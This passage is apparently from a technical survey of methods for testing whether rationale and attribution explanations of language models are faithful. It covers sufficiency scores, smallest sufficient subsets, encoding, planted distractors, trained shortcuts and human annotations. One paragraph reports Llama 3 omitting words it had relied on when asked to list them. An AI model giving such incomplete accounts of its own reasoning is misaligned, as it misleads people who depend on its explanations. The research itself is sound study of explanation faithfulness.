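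Changing the test data has a similar effect to changing the model. In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) trained a classifier on Yelp reviews and tested it on Yelp and on two sets of film reviews. One method they scored was DeepLift, which attributes a prediction to the input by comparing each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input. DeepLift's comprehensiveness rose from .16 on Yelp to .21 and .23 on the film reviews, but the score of random rankings also rose, from .12 to .17 and .19. DeepLift's lead was therefore .04 on all three datasets, and its higher scores do not show that its explanations improved on unfamiliar data. Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend trusting a method on new data only if it beats a random ranking there.

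### What a good score predicts

If a low sufficiency score means that a rationale contains the important information, a model should benefit from learning to focus on that rationale. Kamp and colleagues tested this with human rationales from six datasets. They trained four small classifiers to direct their attention to the marked words, and separately trained models to find those words. Good sufficiency scores predicted neither better classification nor words that were easier to find. For BERT, the correlation between a dataset's average score and the benefit of the rationales was −.49. The negative sign is as expected, but with only six data points the correlation is far from significant.

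Among individual examples, by contrast, worse sufficiency scores went with more correct predictions. On the dataset where BERT gained most from the rationales, its accuracy was 62 percentage points higher on the tenth of examples with the worst sufficiency scores than on the tenth with the best. The difference was 75 points for GPT-Neo but only 1 for ModernBERT. Kamp and colleagues conclude that the score measures the effect of the surrounding words and propose calling it contextual impact.

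Part of this pattern may come from how the scores are calculated. Their worked example uses the probability of the correct label. If they computed all the scores this way, that probability can drop a lot only when the model made it high on the full text, which usually means that the prediction was right. The objective for sequence models would not have this effect because it uses the model's own prediction, right or wrong.

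Despite these problems, the two scores remain in wide use. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses them, with cut-offs from 10 to 50 per cent, to study how removing attention layers affects explanations from LIME and SHAP. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) reports them for six language models alongside normalised deletion curves and a score called infidelity, though on only seven prompts. Infidelity takes the importance values $\phi$ as a prediction of how much a random change $I$ to the input $x$ will lower the model's output $s$, and measures the squared error:

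$$\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\big)^2\Big].$$

Reporting several scores together does not settle which explanation is better. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that any two of sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. This happens with the subsets ab and bc, where bc scores better on sufficiency and ab on comprehensiveness. They argue that "faithful" leaves several choices open: what an explanation claims about the model, which altered inputs are relevant to that claim, and how to combine the results. People who use a score have to justify these choices by the purpose of the explanation. The paper's example is the notice that US lenders must send to rejected applicants, which must give the principal reasons for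 the decision.

The smallest-subset objective specifies most of these choices. A rationale's tokens alone must be enough for the prediction, the altered input is the context reduced to those tokens, and the result is a pass or a fail. None of the three scores includes the remaining criterion, length.

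## Checking whether a sufficient subset misrepresents the model

Even the smallest sufficient rationale can mislead readers. Sufficiency describes what the model outputs when it receives only the rationale. Readers usually assume a rationale shows what the model used when it had the full context, which is a stronger claim and needs separate tests.

### Redundant clues

Suppose a classifier rates a review containing "great, superb and beautiful" as positive, and any one of the three adjectives is enough for that rating. Each adjective is then a smallest sufficient subset. Vafa and colleagues require only one such subset, so a reader may see "superb" alone and conclude that the prediction depends on it, although the rating would stay positive without that word.

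Carter and colleagues look for the alternatives by repeating their backward selection. After finding one sufficient subset, they mask it and search the remaining tokens, and they continue until the model's score on what remains falls below the threshold. The resulting subsets share no tokens, and here they would be the three adjectives. In one beer review, the procedure found three subsets, each enough for a neural network to predict a high aroma rating. Masking all the subsets changes the decision. But a model's score can rise when tokens are masked, so a small sufficient subset may remain among the tokens left over.

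Pooling the subsets from many reviews also helped to compare models. Carter and colleagues trained a recurrent and a convolutional network that performed about equally well, but subsets sufficient for one were usually insufficient for the other. Some of the convolutional network's subsets were general praise, such as "delicious" or "very nice", that was not specific to aroma.

The ban on shared tokens keeps the collection short, but it can exclude other sufficient subsets. Suppose a model predicts "Tokyo" from "capital" together with either of two mentions of "Japan". Once the search has masked "capital" and the first mention, the second mention is not sufficient alone, so the collection contains only one subset. The problem is worse in sequence models because every rationale includes the last token. Unless the tester exempts that token from the ban, the collection will never contain more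 than one subset.

If an exhaustive search is feasible, the tester can list every smallest sufficient subset and report how much they overlap.

| Example | Smallest sufficient subsets | Tokens in all of them | Tokens in at least one | Size of disjoint collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three adjectives | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| "capital" and either "Japan" | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Four-token example | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

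Subsets that are one token larger are also worth including, but only if they contain no smaller sufficient subset. Including the rest would inflate the count, since a five-token rationale in a 40-token context has 35 six-token extensions, and most of them will probably be sufficient too. When listing all these subsets takes too long, the tester can exclude one token of the rationale at a time and repeat the greedy search. If the new rationale is as short as the old one or shorter, the excluded token was replaceable.

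Methods that score each part of a context given all the rest make the opposite mistake. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, score each passage by the information it adds about the output beyond what the other passages provide. They want someone who gives directions to a café, for example, to get the credit, and someone who repeats the advice to get almost none. But by their own proof, exact duplicates both score zero. A smallest sufficient subset would include only one of the two, and neither result shows that they are interchangeable.

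Testing every combination of inputs is easy when there are only two. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) gave ten vision-language models a text, an image or both. In one task, the text and the image described the same network-flow problem. The text alone and the image alone each produced the same answer as the two together in 54.6 per cent of cases, but the models claimed this would happen in 88.3 per cent. Inputs that carry the same information are therefore not always interchangeable for a model, and asking the model which inputs would have been enough can't replace testing them.

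The best defence of reporting a single subset is that the objective is only meant to find tokens that are sufficient, not to determine whether others would also have been sufficient. This defence is fair as long as the reader knows about that limitation.

### Nonsensical remainders

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, shortened inputs by repeatedly removing the least important word, as measured by gradients, as long as the prediction stayed the same. They used a beam search of width five to find even shorter inputs. They shortened only the question in SQuAD (reading comprehension), the hypothesis in SNLI, and the question in VQA (questions about images).

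The remainders averaged 2.3 words on SQuAD and VQA and 1.5 on SNLI. In one SQuAD example, a paragraph explains that Tesla spent Astor's money on experiments in Colorado Springs. The model correctly answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with a confidence of .78. It gave the same answer with a confidence of .91 when the question was just "did".

Feng and colleagues then showed people 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly. The table gives people's accuracy on the complete inputs, on the shortened ones, and on shortened inputs from models that had received extra training. (SQuAD uses F1, which gives credit for partly correct answers.)

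| Task | Complete | Shortened | Shortened, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.6 | 31.7 | 51.6 |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.4 | 27.7 | 32.4 |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.5 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.2 | 60.6 | 63.9 |
| VQA | 76.1 | 40.6 | 51.9 |

People did much worse on most of the shortened inputs, which were designed to leave the model's predictions unchanged. When asked to choose between these and inputs shortened at random to the same length, people split almost evenly on most tasks.

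It is less clear whether the remainders reveal a problem with the model or with the removal rule. The removal rule may be at fault because "did" is unlike any question in the training data, so the model's response to it may have little to do with how it processes real questions. Feng and colleagues' extra training supports this view. They fine-tuned the models to be uncertain on shortened inputs, and the average remainder on SQuAD grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words. In the Tesla example, the remainder became "spend Astor money on ?". Accuracy on complete questions barely changed (77.4 before, 78.0 after), so two models can do equally well on the task and have very different remainders. But this training used the search's own results as negative examples, so some of the growth may only reflect training against that particular search. Compatibility fine-tuning avoids this by using random fragments.

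Other results point to the model. One question asked where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, and the paragraph gave a location for each team. The procedure removed "Broncos" first. The remaining question was still nearly normal English but no longer identified the team, yet the model kept its answer with almost the same confidence. A second model, with a different architecture, also made the same prediction on shortened SNLI inputs 81.3 per cent of the time. Since the sample was balanced across three labels, a model that ignored these inputs would agree about a third of the time. The two models had probably learned some of the same patterns.

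*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) makes a stronger case that such patterns come from the data. Image classifiers trained on the CIFAR-10 dataset made confident predictions with 95 per cent of the image masked, even though people could see nothing meaningful in the remaining pixels. On ImageNet, pixels near the border were enough for both training and testing. Unfamiliar inputs can't explain the accuracy of a network on new images if it was trained on these same pixels. The paper concludes that the patterns are valid statistical regularities of the benchmarks, although a model that relies on them may fail elsewhere. Combining several models reduced the problem, as did masking parts of the input during training.

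To help decide an individual case, the tester can keep the remainder and fill in the missing words with natural text, for example by asking other questions about Tesla that contain "did". If the model answers "Colorado Springs experiments" to most of them, it largely ignores the question, and the odd rationale is accurate. If the answer varies, the rationale reflects how the model handles fragments. The tester should also try an empty question, because if the model gives the same answer, "did" contributes nothing. Carter and colleagues' procedure includes this check, since it returns no subset when the fully masked input already reaches the threshold.

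Feng and colleagues shortened only the question and always kept the paragraph complete, so the words left in the question are only part of the evidence. A rationale for the whole input would have to include words from the paragraph, and "did" would look less strange next to them. Strangeness alone is also no argument against a rationale, because Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between faithfulness and plausibility implies that an accurate explanation of a strange model will look strange.

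### Rationales that signal the answer

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, describe a failure they call encoding, which can arise in classifier methods that train a selector and a predictor together. One such method, L2X, reached 96 per cent accuracy on images of handwritten digits using one pixel per image, although no pixel contains that much information about a digit. The selector had classified each image and encoded the result in the position of the pixel it chose, and the predictor had learned to decode it. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution for such a pair selects at most one feature.

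Their remedy is EVAL-X, which trains its evaluator on random masks so that there is no code for it to learn. Each feature has a one-half chance of being visible, a scheme that Vafa and colleagues found unsuitable for short rationales. Hsia and colleagues found two ways to game EVAL-X. The first selects the words in a film review that are most typical of the label the model predicted. With ten such words, EVAL-X was right 83.7 per cent of the time, compared with 92.5 per cent for the original model on complete reviews. The second tests single words on EVAL-X and returns any from which EVAL-X predicts the required label.

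In Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, the definition covers all these cases. Let $x_v$ be the features in subset $v$, and let $E_v$ equal 1 if the method selects $v$ and 0 otherwise. The method encodes if, for some subsets $v$ and values $a$ that it actually returns,

$$y \;\not\!\perp\!\!\!\perp\; E_v \;\mid\; x_v = a .$$

A method encodes if someone who already knows the values of the selected features learns more about the label $y$ from being told that the method selected them. A method that always selects the same positions cannot encode, because its choice carries no information.

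One of their tests used pictures with four patches. A coloured patch determines which of two animal photographs decides the label. The table gives the scores of five explanations, and higher is better. STRIPE-X, their own measure, is the EVAL-X score minus a large penalty for encoding.

| Selected patches | Encodes? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| The colour and the photograph it points to | no | −.34 | −.38 |
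| Always the same photograph | no | −.61 | −.61 |
| The photograph the colour points to, without the colour | yes | −.41 | −.87 |
| The patch that best supports the predicted label | yes | −.41 | −1.30 |
| A patch whose position signals the label | yes | −.69 | −5.95 |

EVAL-X ranks two of the encoding explanations above the one that always shows the same photograph, and STRIPE-X ranks them below it. But STRIPE-X is based on the principle that every non-encoding explanation should rank above every encoding one, which is too strict for comparing rationales. An explanation that always selects nothing doesn't encode, so it would rank above an informative rationale that encodes slightly.

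Greedy rationalization cannot exploit arbitrary codes because it queries a fixed model that was not able to learn one. A comma can complete a rationale only if the model predicts the target token after receiving it. However, the method's first step makes the same kind of choice as the explanation in the fourth row of the table.

Puli and colleagues use the review "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great" to show how a sufficient subset can misrepresent a model. A model may correctly base its negative rating on "not great". But "terrible" alone is a stronger sign of a negative review, so a search for words that produce the negative label returns "terrible", even though it describes the day. An exhaustive search for the smallest subset could make the same mistake, since "terrible" is one word and "not great" is two.

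The definition is demanding when $y$ is the model's own top prediction. Suppose the model gives a negative rating to 80 per cent of reviews that contain "terrible". Among reviews for which the search returns "terrible" as the whole rationale, 100 per cent have a negative rating, because the search never returns it for a positive one. The selection therefore adds information, and the rationale encodes. A rationale avoids this only if its tokens fix the top prediction for practically every filling, whereas the objective of Vafa and colleagues requires sufficiency only on average.

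The test for odd remainders also works here. The evaluator keeps the rationale, samples natural text around it, and records how often the prediction stays the same. A result of 99 per cent is much less worrying than one of 60 per cent. Readers see the prediction along with the rationale, so the choice of rationale can't leak it to them. The harm comes when a reader wrongly infers that "terrible" would usually lead the model to the same rating.

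With encoding, a rationale can also omit words that determine which other words matter. Puli and colleagues asked the language model Llama 3 to rate reviews and select the words it had relied on. For "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow. That is it", it selected "hollow". When the ending was replaced with an instruction to reverse the adjectives, it selected "resplendent". It left out the ending in more than 70 per cent of cases, even though the prompt instructed it to include every word that had guided its selection. A smallest-subset search would probably leave out the ending too, because one adjective is enough for a rating. To detect this, a tester can change the text outside the rationale and search again. If the search then selects a different word, the selection depended on text outside the rationale.

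The search is more likely to misrepresent the model in two situations. The first is when it runs on a different model from the one being explained. Hsia and colleagues' second trick, for example, is a smallest-subset search on EVAL-X, which reveals little about the original model because that model supplied only the label. The same objection applies when a tester searches with a fine-tuned copy and presents the result as an explanation of the original. The second situation is when the target is a sampled or human-written token, because the search then has information that the context doesn't determine. Puli and colleagues leave this case to future work.

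### Counter-evidence and confidence

A rationale can keep the prediction but misrepresent how firmly the context supported it. In one of Feng and colleagues' SNLI examples, cutting the hypothesis to "dancing" kept the label "contradiction" but lowered its probability from .977 to .706. The probability can also rise if the rationale omits words that counted against the prediction.

Suppose a simple classifier starts at −1.5, adds a score for each word, and converts the total into a probability with the logistic function. In one review, "delightful" scores +4, "clear" +1, "slow" −2 and "long" −1.

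| Words kept | Probability of a positive rating |
|---|---|
| All four | .62 |
| delightful | .92 |
| delightful, slow | .62 |
| delightful, slow, long | .38 |

The smallest sufficient subset is "delightful". A reader who sees only that word would think this was an easy case, but the model was close to undecided. Carter and colleagues show that for models of this form, their procedure never selects a feature that counts against the decision. The objective therefore causes this omission, and a better search would not fix it.

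Requiring the subset to preserve the whole distribution, within a tolerance, partly corrects the problem. If the probability may change by at most .05, the smallest subset in the example becomes "delightful" and "slow", the main evidence on each side. It still leaves out "clear" and "long" because their effects cancel.

Requiring a subset to preserve the model's distribution, and not only its answer, makes explanations longer. When Chowdhury and Manocha shortened the written reasoning of language models, they kept 54 per cent of the steps on average to preserve the answer. To preserve the distribution, they kept 61 per cent with a tolerance of .10 and 66 per cent with .05. Like the Hellinger scores, this stricter condition also counts shifts in probability among tokens other than the top one. A reasonable compromise is to require the same top token with a similar probability, and to ignore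 changes among the rest.

The appropriate condition depends on how people use the model. If the model always outputs its most probable token, keeping that token ranked first preserves everything the user sees, which is the best argument for the original objective. If the model samples its output, a change in the token's probability from .62 to .92 affects how often the user would see it. The probability also matters to anyone deciding how far to trust the prediction.

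Testers who keep the original objective can still report what it leaves out. They can give the probability of the predicted token with the full context and with the rationale alone, then add each omitted token to the rationale separately and record the change. In the example, "slow" lowers the probability by .30 and "long" by .10, while "clear" raises it by .05. For a seven-token rationale in a 40-token context, testing the omitted tokens takes 33 short runs of the model, but it can miss words that lower the probability only in combination. Testers can also repeat the search with the second most probable token as the target. If a model predicts "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, but a few words of the same context are enough for it to predict "Canberra", the report should include both subsets.

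## Testing with planted irrelevant text

Testers who write their own prompts can know part of the right answer in advance. If a prompt contains an irrelevant sentence and a word that the prediction depends on, a good rationale should include the word and leave out the sentence. This lets testers check rationales on prompts too long for an exhaustive search.

### The analogy prompts

Vafa and colleagues used word pairs that Mikolov and colleagues published in 2013 for work on analogies to build a test with planted irrelevant text. The pairs fall into fifteen categories, and each category has its own template. The template for capitals begins "When my flight landed in Japan", and the narrator then changes money and falls asleep. The next sentence, about a bad dream involving a grandmother, is the distractor. The template ends with "I was staying in the capital,", and GPT-2 continues with "Tokyo".

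| Category | Needed word | Subject of the distractor | Correct next word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Japan | a dream about a grandmother | Tokyo |
| Cities in states | Florida | a phone call with a husband | Miami |
| Family | uncles | a favourite song | aunts |
| Opposites | pleasant | an advert on television | unpleasant |
| Past tense | listened | a pinched nerve | listen |

A prompt had to pass three filters. GPT-2 had to complete the pair correctly and make the same prediction with and without the distractor. Both words of the pair had to be single tokens, so that no rationale could contain only half of the needed word. This left 175 prompts.

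None of the filters directly tests whether the prediction depends on the word "Japan", but the templates provide indirect evidence. Prompts in the same category differ only in this word, so it must account for their different answers. The word is unnecessary only when GPT-2 would guess the same capital from a prompt that named no country. Deleting the word from each prompt would identify these cases.

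### Two measures

Vafa and colleagues counted how many rationales contain the needed word and how many contain nothing from the distractor. The table gives both shares for the fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, but only the second for the original model.

| Method | Contains the needed word | Avoids the distractor | Avoids the distractor, original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy rationalization | 1.00 | .43 | .30 |
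| Attention, last layer | .99 | .13 | .03 |
| Attention rollout | 1.00 | .12 | .05 |
| Gradient norms | 1.00 | .06 | .08 |
| Attention, averaged over all layers | 1.00 | .02 | .02 |
| Gradient times embedding | .99 | .01 | .00 |
| Integrated gradients | .99 | .00 | .00 |

The first column is close to 1 for every method because each method adds tokens until the model makes its original prediction again. If that prediction requires "Japan", a rationale without it cannot be sufficient. The column therefore confirms that the prompts work as intended, but it cannot distinguish good methods from bad ones.

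The second column depends heavily on rationale length. The distractor makes up about 17 of the 40 tokens in the capitals prompt, so any rationale with more than 23 tokens must include some of it. Rationales from gradient times embedding average 38 tokens, so they have almost no chance of avoiding it. Seven tokens picked at random, including the last one, would avoid the distractor about 2 per cent of the time. For 14 tokens, the chance is about one in 16,000. Greedy rationalization, at 43 per cent, and averaged attention, at 2 per cent with rationales twice as long, both do far better than chance.

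### Cutting every rationale to the same length

Zhao and Shan repeated the test on a GPT-2 with 354 million parameters, cutting every ranking to the length of the greedy rationale for the same prompt. They included both ReAGent, their own method, and Gradient SHAP, which averages gradients at random points between the input and a set of reference inputs.

The two measures have to be read together, because a rationale consisting of only the last token avoids every distractor, and one consisting of the complete prompt always contains the needed word. The useful figure is the share of rationales that pass both tests. Zhao and Shan do not report it, but their results bound it. If a share $a$ contains the needed word and a share $b$ avoids the distractor, then the share that does both is between $a + b - 1$ and the smaller of $a$ and $b$.

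| Method | Contains the needed word | Avoids the distractor | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy rationalization | 1.000 | .667 | .667 |
| Attention, last layer | .898 | .745 | .643 to .745 |
| ReAGent | .930 | .710 | .640 to .710 |
| Attention, averaged | .936 | .707 | .643 to .707 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.000 | .592 | .592 |
| Integrated gradients | .987 | .503 | .490 to .503 |
| Gradient times embedding | .471 | .471 | 0 to .471 |
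| Attention rollout | .357 | .930 | .287 to .357 |

Attention rollout avoids the distractor most often, but it misses the needed word in almost two thirds of cases. Position probably explains both results, because rollout tends to move weight towards the start of the text. In the capitals template, the first five words come before "Japan" and the distractor comes after it. A rule that kept the first sentence of every prompt would score 1.0 on both measures without using the model.

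Last-layer attention, ReAGent and averaged attention also avoid the distractor more often than greedy rationalization. Greedy's .667 falls within each method's range, so the published figures do not show which of the four does both best.

The length rule accounts for much of the difference from the original test, in which averaged attention avoided the distractor in 2 per cent of cases. Greedy rationalization also improved, from .43 to .667, on the smaller model, so the length rule is not the only difference. A shortened ranking may not be sufficient, so testers who use matched lengths should also report how many of the shortened rationales preserve the prediction.

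### Joined sentences in translation

For translation, Vafa and colleagues used a second sentence as the irrelevant text. They generated English translations of 1,000 German sentences, then randomly joined the sentences and their translations into 500 pairs. If a pair has German sentences $S_1$ and $S_2$ with translations $T_1$ and $T_2$, the new example has the source $S_1S_2$ and the target $T_1T_2$. A rationale for a word in $T_1$ crosses over if it includes a token from $S_2$. For a word in $T_2$, tokens from $S_1$ and $T_1$ count as crossovers. Special start- and end-of-sentence tokens do not count.

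| Method | Source: crossovers per rationale | Source: share that cross over | Target: crossovers per rationale | Target: share that cross over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy rationalization | 0.12 | .09 | 0.12 | .02 |
| Gradient norms | 0.40 | .06 | 0.44 | .06 |
| Attention, averaged | 0.58 | .08 | 0.80 | .12 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.63 | .09 | 2.41 | .24 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.08 | .23 | 1.68 | .14 |
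| Gradient times embedding | 6.25 | .42 | 5.57 | .41 |

On average, greedy rationales contain the fewest tokens from the wrong sentence on both the source and target sides. On the source side, however, they contain at least one wrong token slightly more often than gradient-norm rationales do, and also more often than averaged-attention rationales. For that side, dividing the average number of wrong tokens by the share of rationales that contain any gives about 1.3 wrong tokens per affected greedy rationale, compared with nearly seven for gradient norms.

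Some crossovers may not be mistakes. If both German sentences contain "und", either copy might be enough for the model to produce "and". The model generated the translations from single sentences, and Vafa and colleagues don't describe checking that it makes the same predictions on the joined text. Testers could limit the test to words that the model still predicts on the joined text.

### Is irrelevant text irrelevant to the model?

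On GPT-2 Large, 57 per cent of greedy rationales include part of the distractor, although the model gives the same answer without it. These are not necessarily all errors, because the filter compares only the top prediction. If the distractor lowers the probability of "Tokyo" from .80 to .45 but "Tokyo" remains the top prediction, the prompt passes the filter even though the distractor had a large effect.

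The objective also minimizes the number of tokens, regardless of which sentence they come from. A distractor token can belong to the smallest sufficient subset if it helps the model continue a fragment sensibly. In the template for opposites, for example, the distractor contains "irrelevant", a negated adjective that might make "unpleasant" more likely.

An exhaustive search over the tokens outside the distractor would show whether the distractor tokens in a greedy rationale are useful or errors. With 23 tokens outside the distractor and the last one fixed, there are about 4.2 million subsets, which take seven minutes to check at 10,000 per second. If the smallest sufficient subset among them is longer than the greedy rationale, the distractor tokens made the rationale shorter, and the greedy search correctly included them. If that subset is shorter, the greedy search made a mistake.

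Recent work on other models gives more reason to doubt the premise. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) adds irrelevant sentences before factual questions. These sentences are about physics, another country, or a different fact about the country in the question. In all three cases, certain attention heads attended to the added text and the correct answer's score fell. In *NanoKnow* (2026), adding a passage that lacks the answer lowered a small language model's accuracy by 3.2 points on one question set and 1.5 on another. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), accuracy fell and reasoning became longer as distractors became more similar to the question.

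Stable average accuracy can also hide the effects of task-irrelevant text in a prompt, because some answers may change from right to wrong while others change from wrong to right, as *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) warns. Filtering each prompt separately, as Vafa and colleagues did, is therefore much safer than checking that a distractor leaves average accuracy unchanged.

A distractor can also be too easy to ignore. *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (2025) describes a related problem in tests that hide a fact in a long, unrelated essay, where the mismatch may help the model find the fact. Several of the analogy distractors contain phrases that mark them as digressions, such as "that's a story for another time". A harder test uses distractors on the same topic. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*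 uses 500 sets of three sentences: an output sentence, the input sentence it follows from, and another sentence on the same topic that does not imply the output.

### Training a known shortcut into the model

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, avoid guessing what a model relies on by training it to rely on something they chose. A shortcut here is a simple pattern that predicts the label without the rest of the text. Their procedure for text classifiers has five main steps:

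1. Choose a type of shortcut. In the simplest type, one invented token, "#0" or "#1", determines the label. In another, this token counts only if a further special token is present. In the third, both tokens appear and their order determines the label.
2. Copy some real examples, insert the shortcut tokens at random positions, and set the labels to match. These copies make the dataset 20 per cent larger.
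3. Train one model on the enlarged dataset and another on the original.
4. Test both on examples that all contain the shortcut. The first model should be almost always right, and the second should do no better than chance.
5. Rank the tokens with each attribution method, and measure the share of shortcut tokens among the top $k$, where $k$ is the number of tokens in the shortcut.

For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted single shortcut tokens into ordinary examples without changing the labels, so an invented token alone was not enough to reveal the label. All the models passed the fourth step, with at least 99.7 per cent accuracy for those trained on shortcuts and 50 per cent for the others.

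The table gives results on IMDB film reviews for BERT and an LSTM, an older recurrent network. Each cell lists the scores for the single token, the token in context and the ordered pair.

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient vector | .99, .87, .96 | 1.00, .50, .52 |
| Mean of the gradient's components | .41, .38, .41 | .25, .27, .20 |
| Gradient times embedding | .59, .35, .50 | 1.00, .35, .81 |
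| Integrated gradients, from a mask or unknown-word token | .99, .62, .61 | 1.00, .71, .79 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | .99, .77, .71 | 1.00, .66, .80 |

The method that works best on BERT finds only about half of the tokens in the LSTM's two-token shortcuts. A perfect score on single-token shortcuts is also weak evidence that a method will find harder ones, since gradient times embedding drops from 1.00 to .35 on the LSTM. Each result comes from one training run, so small differences are not reliable.

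Tests with planted text show whether a method finds influential tokens, but those tokens may not be in the smallest sufficient subset. For example, if the classifier would assign the same label to an empty input, the smallest sufficient subset is empty, even though the planted shortcut determines the prediction on the full text.

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) fine-tunes language models on fictitious knowledge, so that the researchers know which training documents an answer came from. Researchers testing rationales could likewise teach a model invented countries and capitals, so that nothing it had learned before would help it guess a capital.

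Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, argue that earlier tests cover only extreme shortcuts. They trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews in which certain actors' names were correlated with positive or negative labels. When 0.3 per cent of the training reviews contained a shortcut, a misleading name lowered accuracy by 33 percentage points. At 1 per cent, the model misclassified every review with a misleading name. Misleading names still lowered accuracy by about four points when the shortcut appeared in only 0.1 per cent of reviews and matched the label 80 per cent of the time.

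Weaker shortcuts are more realistic, but they make the right answer less certain for each example. With the 0.3 per cent shortcut, a "bad" actor's name reduced accuracy on positive reviews from 84 to 54 per cent, so many predictions did not depend on the name. A test of needed words should use only the reviews where changing the name changes the prediction.

Eshuijs and colleagues compared how well attribution scores separate shortcut names from random ones. LIME and their own method, HTA, separated them better than integrated gradients did. HTA uses the attention heads that push the output towards a label, and it needs one pass through the model, compared with 3,000 for LIME. However, HTA can give a high score to a full stop if the model has gathered information from earlier words at that position.

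Cues are less dependable when they are placed in a prompt without training the model on them. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) notes that tests with hidden cues only work if the cues mislead the model, which is becoming uncommon. Testers therefore have to confirm that a cue works before using it. *UNMASK* (2026) does this for suspected shortcuts in classifiers. It takes examples where the cue is present but the true label contradicts it, and tests whether the model predicts the cue's label more often on these than when the cue is absent.

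### Recording which text the model used

In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) design tests in which the model's answer shows where it got the information. They ask, for example, where a Welsh football club has its headquarters. One passage falsely places the club in Ankara, and another places an unrelated wrestling company in Santiago. If the model answers "Ankara" or "Santiago", it used the corresponding passage. If it answers "Newport", it relied on memory. They group the examples by these answers before scoring the explanations, so they do not have to assume that the model ignored the irrelevant passage.

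The MechLight paper tested four methods, including its own, on five language models, and also reversed the order of the passages. Integrated gradients and removing one token at a time tended to favour the later passage, while attention and MechLight, which uses selected attention heads, favoured the earlier one. MechLight did best overall, but every method became less accurate as the context grew longer.

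Position may also affect the test by Pramanik and colleagues. Each of their 2,000 prompts began with an irrelevant passage from a story, followed by a science passage and a question about the science. Attention rollout had the lowest score of ten methods on each of four models, but it was the best at avoiding irrelevant text in Zhao and Shan's test, where the irrelevant sentence came after the needed word. A preference for early tokens would explain both results, although some of the scores that Pramanik and colleagues report are outside the possible range.

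Newer studies have reused the analogy prompts without the original measures. Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Noiser*, ran them on Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with up to nine billion parameters. Like Pramanik and colleagues, they scored the results with soft sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which don't use the known needed word or distractor. In *Noiser*'s results, eight of the ten methods each have the same scores on both Gemma models, to four decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

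### Sample size and a checklist

With 175 prompts, the 95 per cent confidence interval is 36 to 50 per cent for greedy rationalization's 43 per cent, and 9 to 19 per cent for the best baseline, so the lead is clear if the prompts are independent. The matched-length results are much closer, and Zhao and Shan had between 37 and 149 usable prompts, depending on the model. Even with 149, the intervals overlap, at 59 to 74 per cent for greedy rationalization and 63 to 78 per cent for ReAGent. Reliably detecting a difference between 70 and 75 per cent takes about 1,250 independent prompts per method, or fewer if the analysis compares the methods prompt by prompt.

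The analogy prompts are not independent, because all prompts in a category share a template and a distractor. In the worst case, every prompt in a category would give the same result. With fifteen categories of equal size, the interval for greedy rationalization would then widen to about 18 to 68 per cent. Writing new templates would narrow this interval far more than adding countries to the capitals template.

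A tester planning a new version should:

1. Run each prompt in full, without the distractor, and without the needed word. Keep it only if removing the distractor preserves the prediction and roughly its probability, and removing the needed word changes the prediction.
2. Check the distractor for clues. *The Intrusion Pathway* rejects passages that contain the answer, the subject of the question, other answers or subjects of the same kind, or words close in meaning to the answer.
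3. Write dozens of templates, with several distractors for each, including some on the same topic as the question.
4. Vary the order of the needed word and the distractor, and include a baseline that selects tokens by position alone.
5. Report the share of rationales that contain the needed word and avoid the distractor, both at each method's own sufficient length and at a matched length.
6. Calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole templates, and state how many prompts each filter removed.

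## Comparing rationales with human annotations

Planted text gives testers a known answer only on prompts they wrote themselves. For ordinary text, researchers often ask people to mark the words that support a prediction, then compare those words with a method's rationale. This measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, because annotators see the text but not how the model uses it. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Still, the annotations provide a set of words that is enough for a person when nobody can compute the smallest set that is enough for the model.

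### The annotated Lambada passages

In 2021 there was no language-modelling dataset with human rationales, so Vafa and colleagues made one from Lambada, a corpus of narrative passages whose last word people can guess reliably only with the help of the wider context. Each passage needed two volunteers:

1. A selector read the whole passage and ranked 15 words by how much they would help someone guess the last one. The word just before the missing word always had to come first.
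2. A predictor saw the ranked words one at a time, with gaps showing how far apart they were, and guessed the missing word after each. Nobody told the predictor whether a guess was right, since this would have influenced later guesses.
3. The words shown before the first correct guess became the human rationale. Synonyms counted as correct. If the predictor never found the word, another person tried.

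On one sample screen, the predictor has seen "phone", "reception", "able" and "get a", and has to guess what comes next.

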